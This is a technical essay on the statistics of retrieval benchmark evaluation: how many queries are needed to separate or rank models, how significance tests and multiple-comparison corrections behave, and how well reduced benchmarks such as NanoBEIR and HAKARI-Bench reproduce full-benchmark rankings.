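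Scoring fewer results per topic also adds noise. On the news data, detecting a gap of 0.05 took 289 topics with nDCG over the top 1,000 documents, compared with 460 over the top ten.

Shallower judging also raises σ, but often by less than one might expect. Sakai compared judging the top 100 documents of every submitted run with judging only the top 10, which reduced the average number of judgments per topic from 731 to 96. Detecting a gap of 0.10 in average precision then required 101 topics instead of 76, but the total number of judgments fell from 55,556 to 9,696. He still advises collecting as many judgments as the budget allows, to keep the collection reusable.

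### When the target is the full query set

The calculations so far treat the queries as a sample from an infinite population. If the goal is instead to estimate how the models compare on a full set of N queries, the scores on a random subset are already known, and only the scores on the remaining queries are uncertain.

The full-set mean is a weighted average of the subset's mean and the mean of the remaining queries. The subset's error is therefore (1 − n/N) times the difference between those two means. That difference has variance σ²/n + σ²/(N − n), and multiplying by (1 − n/N)² leaves (1 − n/N)σ²/n. The standard error becomes

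standard error = σ/√n × √(1 − n/N)

The second factor is the finite population correction. For 1,000 of 10,000 queries it is √0.9 = 0.95, so the standard error falls only from 0.0079 to 0.0075 when σ is 0.25. The factor is 0.71 for half of the queries and zero for all of them. For small subsets, the standard error still depends mainly on the number of queries, not the percentage.

If n₀ queries are needed without the correction, n₀/(1 + n₀/N) are needed with it. With σ = 0.25, reproducing a gap of 0.01 then takes about 3,300 queries on a benchmark of 10,000. On a medium-sized benchmark of 1,000, it takes about 830, which is most of the benchmark.

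The correction doesn't apply when the target is the wider population, because the full set is then only a sample too. An evaluator who runs all 1,000 SciDocs queries knows exactly which model is better on SciDocs, but the estimate for other searches of the same kind still has a standard error of 0.0079. The correction would wrongly reduce that error to zero.

### Comparing many models at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, which is declaring a difference between two equal models. Comparing every pair of m models takes m(m − 1)/2 tests. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) gives the example of six equal systems, which require 15 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 53%. Tests on one benchmark are not independent, since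 they share models and queries, but the risk still grows with the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 15 tests, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033, which raises the number of queries needed to detect a gap of 0.05 from 199 to about 360. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compares 22 models and tests only neighbours in the ranking, but still runs about 30 tests. It suggests a threshold of about 0.0017 for readers who want to correct for them. Meeting that threshold with the same power takes about 400 queries instead of 199.

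Two other corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/k, where k is the number of tests, then the next with α/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of making even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it declares significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × j/k, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant. With 15 tests, its thresholds rise from 0.0033 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest.

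Some experiments with several models need no correction. Sakai notes that two ordinary t tests are appropriate if a team will adopt a new model only when it beats both of two existing ones, because the team would make a false claim only if both tests came out significant. If beating either one would count as success, the team has two chances of a false positive and needs a correction.

Otero and colleagues tested several statistical procedures on simulated runs based on TREC data, with 3, 5 or 10 systems and 10, 30 or 50 topics. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, false positives were far too common. A randomised version of Tukey's test compares each observed gap with the largest gap that appears when the scores are shuffled among systems within each topic. It kept false positives at the intended 5%, but with 5 or 10 systems it had almost no chance of detecting every real difference.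 The researchers recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which had more power, although the choice of Wilcoxon is disputed.

### Does the t test require normal scores?

With enough queries, the t test only needs the mean difference between two models to be roughly normal. A common objection to the test is that the differences on individual queries are far from normal, since nDCG@10 is limited to values from 0 to 1, many queries have a difference of exactly zero, and a few have very large ones. By the central limit theorem, the mean difference still becomes roughly normal as queries are added, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

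Researchers have compared the t test with tests that don't assume a normal distribution. The randomisation, or permutation, test flips the sign of each paired difference at random, many thousands of times, and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The bootstrap repeatedly draws n queries from the sample with replacement and measures how much the mean varies.

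Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2009), in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared the t test, the randomisation test and the bootstrap on 18,820 pairs of TREC runs. With 50 topics, the p-values of the t test and the randomisation test typically differed by 0.007. With 10 topics they differed by 0.037, which is enough to change some conclusions. The bootstrap's p-values were systematically too small compared with the t test's, especially with few topics. Smucker et al. prefer the randomisation test but consider the t test suitable even for small samples.

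Significance tests can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Urbano and colleagues simulated scores for pairs of systems whose true means they controlled, and computed more than 500 million p-values. When the systems were equal and there were 50 topics, the t test and the permutation test gave false positives 5% of the time, as intended, and the bootstrap 5.9%. The bootstrap's rate got closer to 5% as topics were added. So when the query set is large, there is little reason to distrust bootstrap intervals like those in *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), which resamples the queries of each of its 35 test sets 5,000 times. That paper also treats differences of 0.004 or less as a tie, which is useful because a very large query set can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

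The Wilcoxon test replaces the differences with their ranks by size. Urbano and colleagues found that it produced too many false positives, and that the problem grew with the number of topics, so they recommend abandoning it. But *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* reports that it has good error rates and more power than the t test. The simulations define equal systems differently. Otero and colleagues, who also favour Wilcoxon, generate equal systems from the same model on every topic, so neither has an advantage on any topic. Urbano and colleagues require only that the two systems have the same overall distribution of scores, so one can win often by a little and lose occasionally by a lot.

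That second situation can easily arise with real models. Suppose a new model gains 0.05 on 80 queries and loses 0.20 on the other 20. The mean difference is zero and the t test gives a p-value of 1, but the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.01 in the new model's favour, because ranking the differences understates the size of the losses. Since benchmarks rank models by their mean scores, the t test or the permutation test is a better match, with Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when there are many models.

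## How many queries does a whole ranking need?

A few hundred queries can be enough to put most models in roughly the right order, but correctly ordering models with close scores can take thousands. Suppose ten models are spaced 0.01 apart in mean nDCG@10, and the per-query score differences between any two models have a standard deviation of 0.25. About 170 random queries then give an average Kendall's τ of 0.80, while getting all ten in the right order 95% of the time takes about 4,000. Published advice ranges from 25 queries to more than 1,000, largely because researchers considered different gaps between models, different measures and different standards of success.

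### From swapped pairs to Kendall's τ

Suppose one model is truly better than another by some gap. On n random queries, the observed mean difference is roughly normal around that gap, with a standard error of σ/√n. The models swap places when the observed difference falls below zero, so

swap probability = Φ(−gap × √n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a gap of 0.05, a σ of 0.25 and 50 queries, z is −1.41 and the swap probability is 7.9%.

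Rassin and colleagues report the share of pairs in opposite order, (1 − τ)/2, as an error rate next to τ because it is easier to interpret. Its expected value is the average of the swap probabilities, which gives

expected τ = 1 − 2 × average swap probability over all pairs

The pairs share models and queries, so their swaps are not independent. This dependence affects how much τ varies from one query subset to the next, but not its expected value.

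Take three models, with A 0.01 ahead of B and B 0.05 ahead of C. A is then 0.06 ahead of C. With σ = 0.25 for every pair, the formulas give:

| Queries | A and B swap | B and C swap | A and C swap | Expected τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.9% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 0.66 |
| 200 | 28.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 10.3% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.998 |

At 50 queries, 76% of the expected swaps are between A and B, and at 200 queries, 99% are. Beyond 200, adding queries does almost nothing except help separate A from B. Reaching an expected τ of 0.90 takes about 670 queries for all three models, but only 68 for B and C alone.

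A single subset can give a τ far from the expected value. Three models form only three pairs, so τ can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. The expected τ of 0.93 at 1,000 queries means about 90% of subsets reproduce the ranking, while the other 10% swap A and B and score 0.33.

These figures are for estimating how the models rank on the wider population of queries. If the goal is to estimate their ranking on the full query set, the finite population correction applies. With 1,000 of a benchmark's 2,000 queries, A and B then swap in 3.7% of subsets instead of 10.3%, and the expected τ rises to 0.98.

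An evaluator can apply the same calculation to a published leaderboard by treating the gaps between its scores as the true gaps. The result will usually be too optimistic for the wider population, because chance spreads the scores out. When σ is 0.25, two equally good models scored on 50 queries differ by 0.028 on average, and that difference would enter the formula as a true gap.

### What the early experiments found

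In 1975, Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen said that experiments sometimes need more than 1,000 topics. Sakai quotes their reasons: real collections are large, significant results are desirable, and researchers needed to study how systems scale up. In 1979, Gilbert and Spärck Jones considered 500 requests instead because they doubted that anyone could obtain 1,000. Spärck Jones also suggested disregarding score differences below 0.05 and treating those above 0.10 as material.

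Later researchers split topics into two sets and checked whether both sets ordered the systems the same way. *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous* (Ferro and Sanderson, 2024) describes the first such experiment, which Zobel published in 1998. He divided the 50 topics of TREC-5 into halves and compared every pair of submitted runs (a run is one system's results for all topics), about 4,500 pairs. He found only 7 pairs in which one run was significantly better on one half but no better on the other, and concluded that such experiments give reliable results.

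Seven in 4,500 is 0.16%, but this isn't a swap probability, because Zobel counted a failure only if the first half had shown a significant difference, and many of the 4,500 pairs had not. Also, most pairs that differ significantly in a large evaluation campaign differ by a wide margin. If nothing else is known about the gap, a difference that just reaches the 5% level has about an 8% chance of reversing on a second topic set of the same size, and the chance falls quickly for larger differences.

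Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, supported the rule of thumb that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 are better. They used 21 sets of queries, each a rewording of the same 50 topics, with nine runs per set. They then checked how consistently each measure ordered the runs. Rewording a topic is probably a milder test than replacing it with a new one. Even in this test, the share of the top 30 documents that were relevant had about twice the average error rate of average precision. For the share of the top ten, they advised using many more than 50 queries or requiring a very large difference in scores.

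Two years later, the same researchers found larger errors than they had expected (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002). In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, they randomly split the topics of several TREC collections fifty times, dropped the worst quarter of the runs, and recorded how often two runs changed order for a given gap between their scores. With 50 topics, two systems had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision for 95% confidence that another 50 topics would give the same order. The researchers extrapolated this figure from error rates measured on up to 25 topics, because splitting 50 topics leaves only 25 on each side.

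Their threshold is consistent with the power analysis by Webber and colleagues. The results from two sets both contain sampling error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × σ/√n. With 50 topics, the observed gap must be about 0.33σ for 95% confidence. A threshold of 0.05 to 0.06 therefore implies a σ of 0.15 to 0.18 for average precision. Webber and colleagues considered a difference of 0.06 to 0.08 detectable with 50 topics, which implies a σ of 0.15 to 0.20, assuming 80% power.

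Sanderson and Zobel reported in 2005 that even a significant difference was unreliable if it came from 25 topics or fewer. They also estimated that judging only the top ten documents of each run, rather than the top 100, would let assessors cover 357 to 454 topics with the effort normally needed for 50.

Web search seemed to require even more queries. *A framework for determining necessary query set sizes to evaluate web search* (2005) compared ten search engines on 896 queries, using human judgments of each engine's top ten results. The researchers resampled the queries to estimate how confident they could be that one engine would beat another on a random query set of a given size. They concluded that a repeatable web evaluation needs many more queries than earlier work had suggested, and that a single test is quite likely to find significant differences that don't generalize.

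In 2009 Voorhees could test sets of 50 topics without extrapolating. She split 100 TREC topics in half and occasionally found that one system was significantly better than another on one half and significantly worse on the other. According to Sakai, she concluded that 50 topics were clearly too few when the measure was the share of the top ten documents that were relevant. She advised researchers to distrust conclusions based on a single test collection, even with more stable measures.

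### Why similar systems are harder to rank

A TREC track compares systems from many research groups, but a researcher usually compares several versions of one system. Ferro and Sanderson tested whether results from comparing many groups' systems also apply to comparing one group's. Their largest collection was the 2004 Robust track, with 249 topics and 110 runs. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew two separate topic sets of equal size and counted the pairs of runs that the two sets ranked in opposite order by nDCG. They then repeated the count using only the runs of one group, FUB. The table converts their counts to τ.

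| Topics in each set | All runs: pairs in opposite order | τ between the sets | FUB's runs: pairs in opposite order | τ between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1% | 0.50 | 39.1% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 19.9% | 0.60 | 33.5% | 0.33 |
| 25 | 13.3% | 0.73 | 21.8% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 9.7% | 0.81 | 15.0% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 6.8% | 0.86 | 10.7% | 0.79 |
| 125 | 6.1% | 0.88 | 9.1% | 0.82 |

Ferro and Sanderson found that 13.3% of all pairs changed order with 25 topics per set, the same number Zobel used. This is about 80 times his 0.16%, mainly because they counted every reversal, even when neither set showed a significant difference.

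Two small query sets agree with each other less than either agrees with the population they were drawn from. If each set reverses the population's order of a pair of runs with probability p, the two sets disagree on that pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which lies between p and 2p. The average swap probability is therefore between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. For all runs at 50 topics, it is between 4.8% and 9.7%, so the expected τ with the population's order is between 0.81 and 0.90.

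FUB's runs changed order about one and a half times as often as the whole field's, but one group's runs can also be easier to rank. On a 2018 track with 50 topics, the RMIT group's five runs changed order 10.0% of the time with 25 topics per set, against 12.2% for the full set of runs. RMIT's scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.719, and two of the ten pairs accounted for nearly all of the changes. The top two runs, at 0.7190 and 0.7143, changed order in 56% of the splits, and the next two, at 0.6525 and 0.6410, in 43%. Seven of the other eight pairs never changed order, and the eighth did in about 1% of the splits.

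A disagreement rate of 56% is higher than the 50% expected by chance. This can happen when the topic set is split into two halves, because their average must equal the full result. If two runs are nearly tied overall, the one that scores higher on one half scores lower on the other. Sanderson and Zobel had warned that this dependence could inflate the measured errors. Ferro and Sanderson tested this by also drawing topics with replacement. On the 2004 track, the disagreement rate at 125 topics was 6.1% with or without replacement. On the 2018 track, it was 12.2% without replacement and 10.5% with it, so the dependence may inflate error rates somewhat in small collections.

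Voorhees and Buckley had reported the opposite pattern in 2002, with fewer errors among runs from the same group. Ferro and Sanderson suspect that data selection caused this. Voorhees and Buckley appear to have dropped the worst quarter of the runs when comparing all groups but kept them when comparing within groups, where they would have supplied some pairs that were easy to rank. They also combined tracks according to the absolute gap between runs, although the same gap can be large on one track and small on another.

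Significant results were even less repeatable than the order. Ferro and Sanderson calculated the likelihood that a significant result on one topic set would not recur on the other. With 50 topics and a correction for multiple comparisons, it was 14% for all runs and 71% for FUB's runs. Most of these failures could have occurred without a reversal, because when two versions of a system are close, both sets can rank them in the same order while only one shows a significant difference.

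Ferro and Sanderson also conclude that 40–50% of uncorrected significant results are probably false positives, because roughly that share disappeared when they applied a correction. This estimate is probably too high, because a correction also removes real differences that are too small to pass the stricter threshold.

### Rankings of newer models

All of these split-topic experiments used runs from 2018 or earlier, before embedding models and language-model rerankers became common in such comparisons. The closest recent equivalent is in *Rank-Deviation Quality*, which proposes a measure that compares a model's results with an ordered list of correct answers. The researchers ran 12 reranking systems on 5,000 searches for places such as shops and restaurants, then drew random subsets of the queries and compared how the systems ranked on each subset with how they ranked on all 5,000.

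Reaching an average τ of 0.80 took 200 queries with the proposed measure, 300 with nDCG over the top five results, and 750 with average precision over the top five. It took 250 with rank-biased precision, which gives each rank a fixed fraction of the weight of the rank above. At τ = 0.80, 6 or 7 of the 66 pairs are still in opposite order.

With nDCG, these rerankers needed at least six times as many queries as the 2004 runs, which reached an expected τ of at least 0.81 with 50 topics. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a top-five score uses fewer results, but it suggests that rules based on TREC runs can give far too few queries for a group of similar rerankers. General web search, or models with closer scores, could require even more.

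These figures show how many queries each measure needs to reach its own final ranking, which may not be the ranking users would prefer. A measure that sorted systems alphabetically by name would give a τ of 1 after a single query. Needing 200 queries instead of 300 is an advantage only if the proposed measure also captures what matters in the application.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested 11 current retrieval systems, but it varied which documents were judged rather than the queries. Each system added its results to the pool of documents to be judged, and the researchers simulated adding the systems in 500 random orders on each dataset. On Natural Questions and TREC-COVID, no two systems changed places. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, 53.8% of the orders produced a reversal, nearly always between two systems whose final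 scores differed by 0.000014. No two systems with scores more than 0.001 apart changed places on any dataset.

The unstable pairs were the same ones the researchers could not separate statistically when they resampled the queries. Sampling queries also swaps models separated by much larger gaps than adding judgments did here. With 1,000 random queries and a σ of 0.25, two models swap 45% of the time if they are 0.001 apart, and still swap 10% of the time if they are 0.01 apart.

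### Why the recommended numbers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The next table applies five criteria to the ten models spaced 0.01 apart, again with σ = 0.25.

| Criterion | Queries |
|---|---|
| Average τ of 0.80 | 170 |
| Average τ of 0.90 | 440 |
| Best model first in 95% of subsets | 1,700 |
| All ten in the right order in 95% of subsets | 4,000 |
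| 80% power to detect the gap between any two neighbours | 4,900 |

Every row uses the same models and queries, but the number of queries needed differs by a factor of nearly 30. At 1,000 queries the average τ is 0.96, which would satisfy most researchers, but the second-best model still beats the best in 10% of subsets.

The number of queries needed also depends on whether a study compares a subset's ranking with the true order or with another subset's ranking. For these ten models, a random set of 200 queries has an expected τ of 0.82 with the true order, while two separate sets of 200 have an expected τ of 0.72 with each other. A split-half study will therefore give a higher estimate of the queries needed than a study that compares subsets with a much larger full set, even if both use the same threshold for τ.

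The choice of models has a similar effect. On the same 200 queries, expected τ falls from 0.82 for all ten models to 0.67 for the top five, because the easy comparisons between strong and weak models are gone. Zobel, like Ferro and Sanderson, included every submitted run in track-wide comparisons, which kept many easy pairs. Voorhees and Buckley removed the weakest quarter, which tends to raise the error rate. A leaderboard team that cares mainly about the leading models should calculate τ for them separately.

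In Ferro and Sanderson's data, the disagreement rate roughly halves when the number of topics quadruples. A measure with twice the error rate of another therefore needs roughly four times as many topics to reach the same reliability. Buckley and Voorhees found that precision at 30 had twice the error rate of average precision.

The error for a single pair eventually falls much faster than this. The average falls slowly because a large group of systems contains pairs with gaps of every size. Adding queries makes some pairs easy to separate, but closer ones remain uncertain. The share of uncertain pairs shrinks roughly as the standard error does, in proportion to 1/√n.

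Voorhees and Buckley had to extrapolate for anything above 25 topics, and the same square-root rule can be used to check such extrapolation. The rule predicts from Ferro and Sanderson's results at 25 topics that disagreement rates at 125 topics would be 5.9% for all runs and 9.7% for FUB's. The observed rates were 6.1% and 9.1%. If the rule held beyond 125 topics, a τ of 0.90 between two topic sets would take about 185 topics per set for all runs and 420 for FUB's.

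Extrapolating from very small sets is riskier. From 5 topics, the rule predicts 11.2% disagreement at 25 topics for all runs, but the observed rate was 13.3%. The rule also fails once the standard error is smaller than the gaps between neighbouring models. For the ten evenly spaced models, it predicts that the average swap probability falls from 8.9% at 200 queries to 4.0% at 1,000, but the full calculation gives 2.2%. If two models are exactly tied, the rule's prediction is too low, because the pair swaps half the time however many queries the evaluator adds.

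## How well do today's reduced benchmarks reproduce the full ranking?

Reduced benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order as the larger benchmarks they stand in for, with Spearman correlations of about 0.97 or 0.98. They are much less reliable at ordering models with similar scores, and their scores can differ from those on the larger benchmarks by more than 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from dropping queries, because the developers removed documents at the same time.

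### How developers shrink a benchmark

The company Zeta Alpha released NanoBEIR in 2024. Its dataset page lists 13 smaller versions of BEIR datasets, each with 50 queries and up to 10,000 documents. Together they have about 650 queries, compared with about 40,000 in the originals.

MMTEB cuts less. It keeps up to 1,000 random queries per retrieval dataset and 250 top-ranked documents per query. Many of these documents are hard negatives, irrelevant documents that models tend to rank high.

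*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) applies the NanoBEIR approach to 35 benchmarks, producing 551 retrieval tasks in 43 languages with about 73,000 queries. A third of the tasks are NanoBEIR's 13 datasets in 14 language editions. For tasks without an existing small version, Tateno selected up to 200 queries and kept all their relevant documents. Tateno then added any documents labelled non-relevant, followed by the first documents in the original file, up to a total of about 10,000.

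InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) says RTEB tests how well embedding models generalize, using both open and private datasets. RTEB sets a minimum dataset size instead of a maximum. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* says every dataset has at least 1,000 documents and 50 queries, so that it is large enough to be meaningful. RTEB is not a cut-down copy of a larger benchmark, so there is no full ranking to check it against. Fifty queries is a low minimum for comparing models on a single dataset. If paired differences have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25, only a gap of about 0.10 or more can be detected reliably.

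| Benchmark | Queries per dataset | Documents per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR | 50 | up to 10,000 |
| MMTEB, larger retrieval datasets | 1,000, drawn at random | up to 250,000 |
| HAKARI-Bench | 50 to 200 | about 1,000 to 10,000 |
| RTEB | at least 50 | at least 1,000 |

### What MMTEB's checks covered

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose the limit of 250 documents per query after testing seven embedding models on the sparsely judged Natural Questions (NQ) and the densely judged TREC-COVID. For each query, they kept between 2 and 500 of the documents that one embedding model ranked highest, then compared the results with those from the whole collection.

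On NQ, the seven models stayed in the same order even when each query had only its relevant document and one hard negative. On TREC-COVID, the order began to change at 100 documents per query and kept changing as the number fell, probably because a short list leaves out most of the relevant documents. Scores on both datasets stayed fairly close to the originals at 100 documents or more, so 250 documents per query was a cautious choice.

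Neither check varied the number of queries, so the case for using 1,000 rests on sampling theory, which applies because the queries were drawn at random. With σ = 0.25, 1,000 of NQ's 3,452 queries estimate the gap between two models on the full query set with a standard error of 0.0067. That is precise enough to detect a gap of about 0.02 on NQ alone, and averaging over several datasets is more precise.

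Enevoldsen and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the original English MTEB and a version with every task replaced by its faster variant. This figure covers the whole benchmark, including classification, clustering and sentence similarity. Only about 15 of the original 56 tasks are retrieval, so the retrieval ranking could change noticeably without changing the overall one much.

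The correlation fell to 0.90 for the final version, which also has fewer tasks. Three small English models did worse on this version, probably because they had trained on NQ and MS MARCO, which it leaves out. So the choice of datasets seems to have changed the ranking more than shrinking them did.

### How HAKARI-Bench compares with larger benchmarks

Tateno compared rankings on the small datasets with official results for the retrieval parts of MTEB v2 and MMTEB v2, and for English BEIR.

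| Larger benchmark | Models | Tasks | Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Average rank change | Largest rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB v2 retrieval | 18 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.912 to 0.998 | 0.7 | 2 |
| MMTEB v2 retrieval | 24 | 18 | 0.975 | 0.915 to 0.995 | 1.2 | 4 |
| BEIR | 19 | 13 | 0.973 | 0.882 to 0.997 | 0.9 | 3 |

Only the BEIR row compares a reduced benchmark with a full one. MTEB v2 and MMTEB v2 include datasets that Enevoldsen and colleagues had already shrunk, so the first two rows partly measure how well a very small version reproduces a moderately small one.

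Tateno calculated the intervals by resampling the list of models 10,000 times. The intervals therefore reflect how much the correlation depends on which models are compared, but not how much it depends on which queries the small datasets contain. The selection of models is also limited. Nearly all have about a billion parameters or fewer, none is a paid commercial model, and Tateno excluded any without a complete set of official results.

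### What a correlation of 0.97 can hide

A high Spearman correlation is easy to reach when the models' scores are far apart. The 18 models in the MTEB v2 comparison have official average scores from 28.8 to 61.8, so even a crude test could separate the highest-scoring models from the lowest.

A benchmark that sorted 24 models into six groups of four, from best to worst, but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.974 with the true ranking, almost exactly the figure for MMTEB v2. With 18 models in groups of three, the average would be 0.975. HAKARI-Bench may not order close models at random, but a correlation of this size doesn't rule it out.

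Agreement between the same rankings looks weaker when measured by Kendall's τ. The ranks Tateno published give a τ of 0.92 for MTEB v2, just above the usual threshold of 0.90, and 0.89 for MMTEB v2, just below it. Among the top five models in the official MMTEB v2 ranking, three of the ten pairs change order, so τ is only 0.40. For the top five on MTEB v2, τ is 0.80.

Agreement with the full ranking also depends on how task scores are combined. Tateno ranked the models by Borda score, which gives a model 100 points for coming first on a task, 0 for coming last and evenly spaced values in between, then averages the points across tasks. Many leaderboards average nDCG@10 instead. Reranking the same models by their published nDCG@10 averages lowers every measure of agreement.

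| | MTEB v2, Borda score | MTEB v2, average nDCG@10 | MMTEB v2, Borda score | MMTEB v2, average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Largest rank change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Same model first? | yes | no | yes | no |

Tateno cites the matching first places as evidence that the small datasets reproduce the top of the ranking, but by average nDCG@10 the winner changes on both benchmarks. On MTEB v2, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B officially ranks first with 61.8 points but comes third on the small version. On MMTEB v2, the official winner leads by almost 5 points, yet on the small version it finishes 1.1 points behind a model that officially ranks sixth. The correlations for Borda scores are therefore not a reliable guide to which model has the highest average score.

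### Fifty queries per dataset, but 650 in the average

It may seem surprising that NanoBEIR works as well as it does, since 50 queries are too few for most comparisons. The overall score, however, averages 13 datasets. If σ is the same on each, its standard error is

(1/13) × √(13 × σ²/50) = σ/√650

With σ = 0.25, this is 0.0098, compared with 0.035 for a single dataset. The next table shows the resulting swap probabilities, assuming the queries were drawn at random.

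| True gap in nDCG@10 | One dataset, 50 queries | Average of 13 datasets, 650 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.02 | 28.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 7.9% | about 0 |

The correlations for MTEB v2 and MMTEB v2 are based on even more queries, up to 2,000 and 3,600 respectively. None of the three figures supports using 50 queries from a single dataset to rank models.

Results for single tasks are much less stable. On one long-document task in the MMTEB v2 comparison, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.66, and one model moved 20 places. This task had also changed in other ways, because Tateno merged eight tests with different document lengths into one set of 100 queries and 100 documents.

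*UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) gives examples of both uses of NanoBEIR. Its retrieval model combines two scoring methods, one that compares whole texts and one that compares individual word pieces. On ArguAna, a dataset of arguments, the first method scores 67.4 and the second 51.7. On NFCorpus, a medical dataset, the first scores 34.3 and the second 40.4. With 50 queries and σ = 0.25, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, so the difference on ArguAna is convincing but the one on NFCorpus could be due to chance.

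They also used the 13-dataset average to compare two ways of turning a text into a single vector, and found one better by 0.8 points. With 650 queries, this difference is significant only if σ is below about 0.10. Two variants of the same model may well agree that closely, but we can't confirm it from the average scores alone. When σ is 0.25, the gap must be about 2.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with NanoBEIR.

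More tasks help, but models with very close scores remain hard to separate. Tateno resampled the tasks within each of the 35 benchmarks 2,000 times and recalculated the overall scores of 33 embedding models. The models in second to fourth place, which were about 0.1 point apart, swapped places in 31% to 45% of the resamples. The top model was 1.1 points ahead of the second and stayed first in every resample.

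Each model's score had a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points, but the lead of 1.1 points was secure because comparing the models on the same queries removes the variation in difficulty that they share. Tateno advises against treating a difference of less than 1 point as a difference in rank.

This resampling tests whether the order would hold with a different mix of tasks, but not with different queries, because every task kept the same queries throughout. In the NanoBEIR tasks, if a set of 50 English queries is unrepresentative, its translations are likely to be just as unrepresentative. Tateno's overall score at least counts all 182 of these tasks as one benchmark.

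### Scores do not carry over

Abdallah and colleagues ran their model on both BEIR and NanoBEIR. On the 13 datasets in both, the model's average nDCG@10 was 58.8 on the full versions and 70.5 on the small ones. The difference varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | BEIR | NanoBEIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 | 39.8 | 66.1 | +26.4 |
| MS MARCO | 46.8 | 69.0 | +22.2 |
| SciDocs | 23.6 | 45.4 | +21.8 |
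| NQ | 67.8 | 82.1 | +14.3 |
| SciFact | 78.6 | 83.9 | +5.4 |
| NFCorpus | 38.8 | 39.2 | +0.4 |

Touché-2020 is the most informative case because the full dataset has only 49 test queries. NanoBEIR includes them all, so missing queries can't explain the 26-point rise in its score. The likely cause is the smaller collection, which contains fewer documents that the model could mistake for relevant ones. NFCorpus has only about 3,600 documents to begin with, and its score hardly changed.

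The gap between two models can stay the same on a reduced benchmark even when both scores change. LateOn, which is slightly smaller than Abdallah and colleagues' model, averages 56.0 on the 13 full datasets and 67.5 on NanoBEIR. Abdallah and colleagues' model scored 70.4 in the matching NanoBEIR run. It led LateOn by 2.9 points on both benchmarks, although both models scored almost 12 points higher on NanoBEIR. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the choice of 650 queries alone could easily shift the gap by a point. LateOn's official BEIR scores also come from runs that cut documents off earlier, which accounts for about half a point of the lead across all of BEIR.

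Small datasets can also lower scores. In Tateno's comparisons, they gave averages about 7 points higher than MTEB v2 but about 7 points lower than MMTEB v2. Two multilingual tasks account for about 5.5 points of that drop in the 18-task average. Average scores fell from 64.2 to 17.1 on Belebele and from 65.5 to 13.2 on MLQA. The official versions of these tasks search separately for each language or pair of languages, whereas the small versions combine many of these searches in one collection of 10,000 documents.

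Reduced benchmarks can also shrink the gaps between models. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, official scores ranged from 27.5 to 92.9, but the weakest model scored 74.1 on the small version. Across all ten MTEB v2 tasks, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 33 points to 23. A 1-point lead on a small dataset may therefore correspond to a larger lead on the full one. A sample-size calculation has to use gaps and a σ measured on the same version.

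### Fewer queries and fewer documents at the same time

Dropping queries adds random error, which shrinks as more queries are kept. Dropping documents can consistently favour one kind of model, and adding queries doesn't remove that advantage. NanoBEIR and HAKARI-Bench drop both queries and documents, so the correlation between a reduced benchmark and its full version measures the combined effect.

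Some rank changes are too large for missing queries to plausibly explain. On MTEB v2, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B officially leads jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano by 3.0 points, but on the small version it trails by 0.1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 queries on each of the ten tasks, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a reversal of that size would almost never happen by chance. Even with 50 queries per task, the probability of a swap would be only 0.3%.

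The smaller collections could have caused this reversal, but so could differences in how the models were run. The official results come from MTEB's own repository, while Tateno ran the small datasets separately. Tateno gave each model at most one query prompt and one document prompt for all tasks, and notes that this can be unfair to models designed for a different instruction for each kind of task. For each embedding model and task, Tateno also tried two ways of comparing vectors and kept the higher score.

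The largest rank change in the published comparisons is easier to link to the documents. On the small version of MMTEB v2, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 rose from 22nd to 18th place, and its average score rose by 6 points while most models' averages fell. Tateno attributes the higher rank to a smaller collection that suits a model strong in English. The merged Belebele and MLQA collections may also have contributed, since the scores of a model that already does badly in other languages can't fall much further there.

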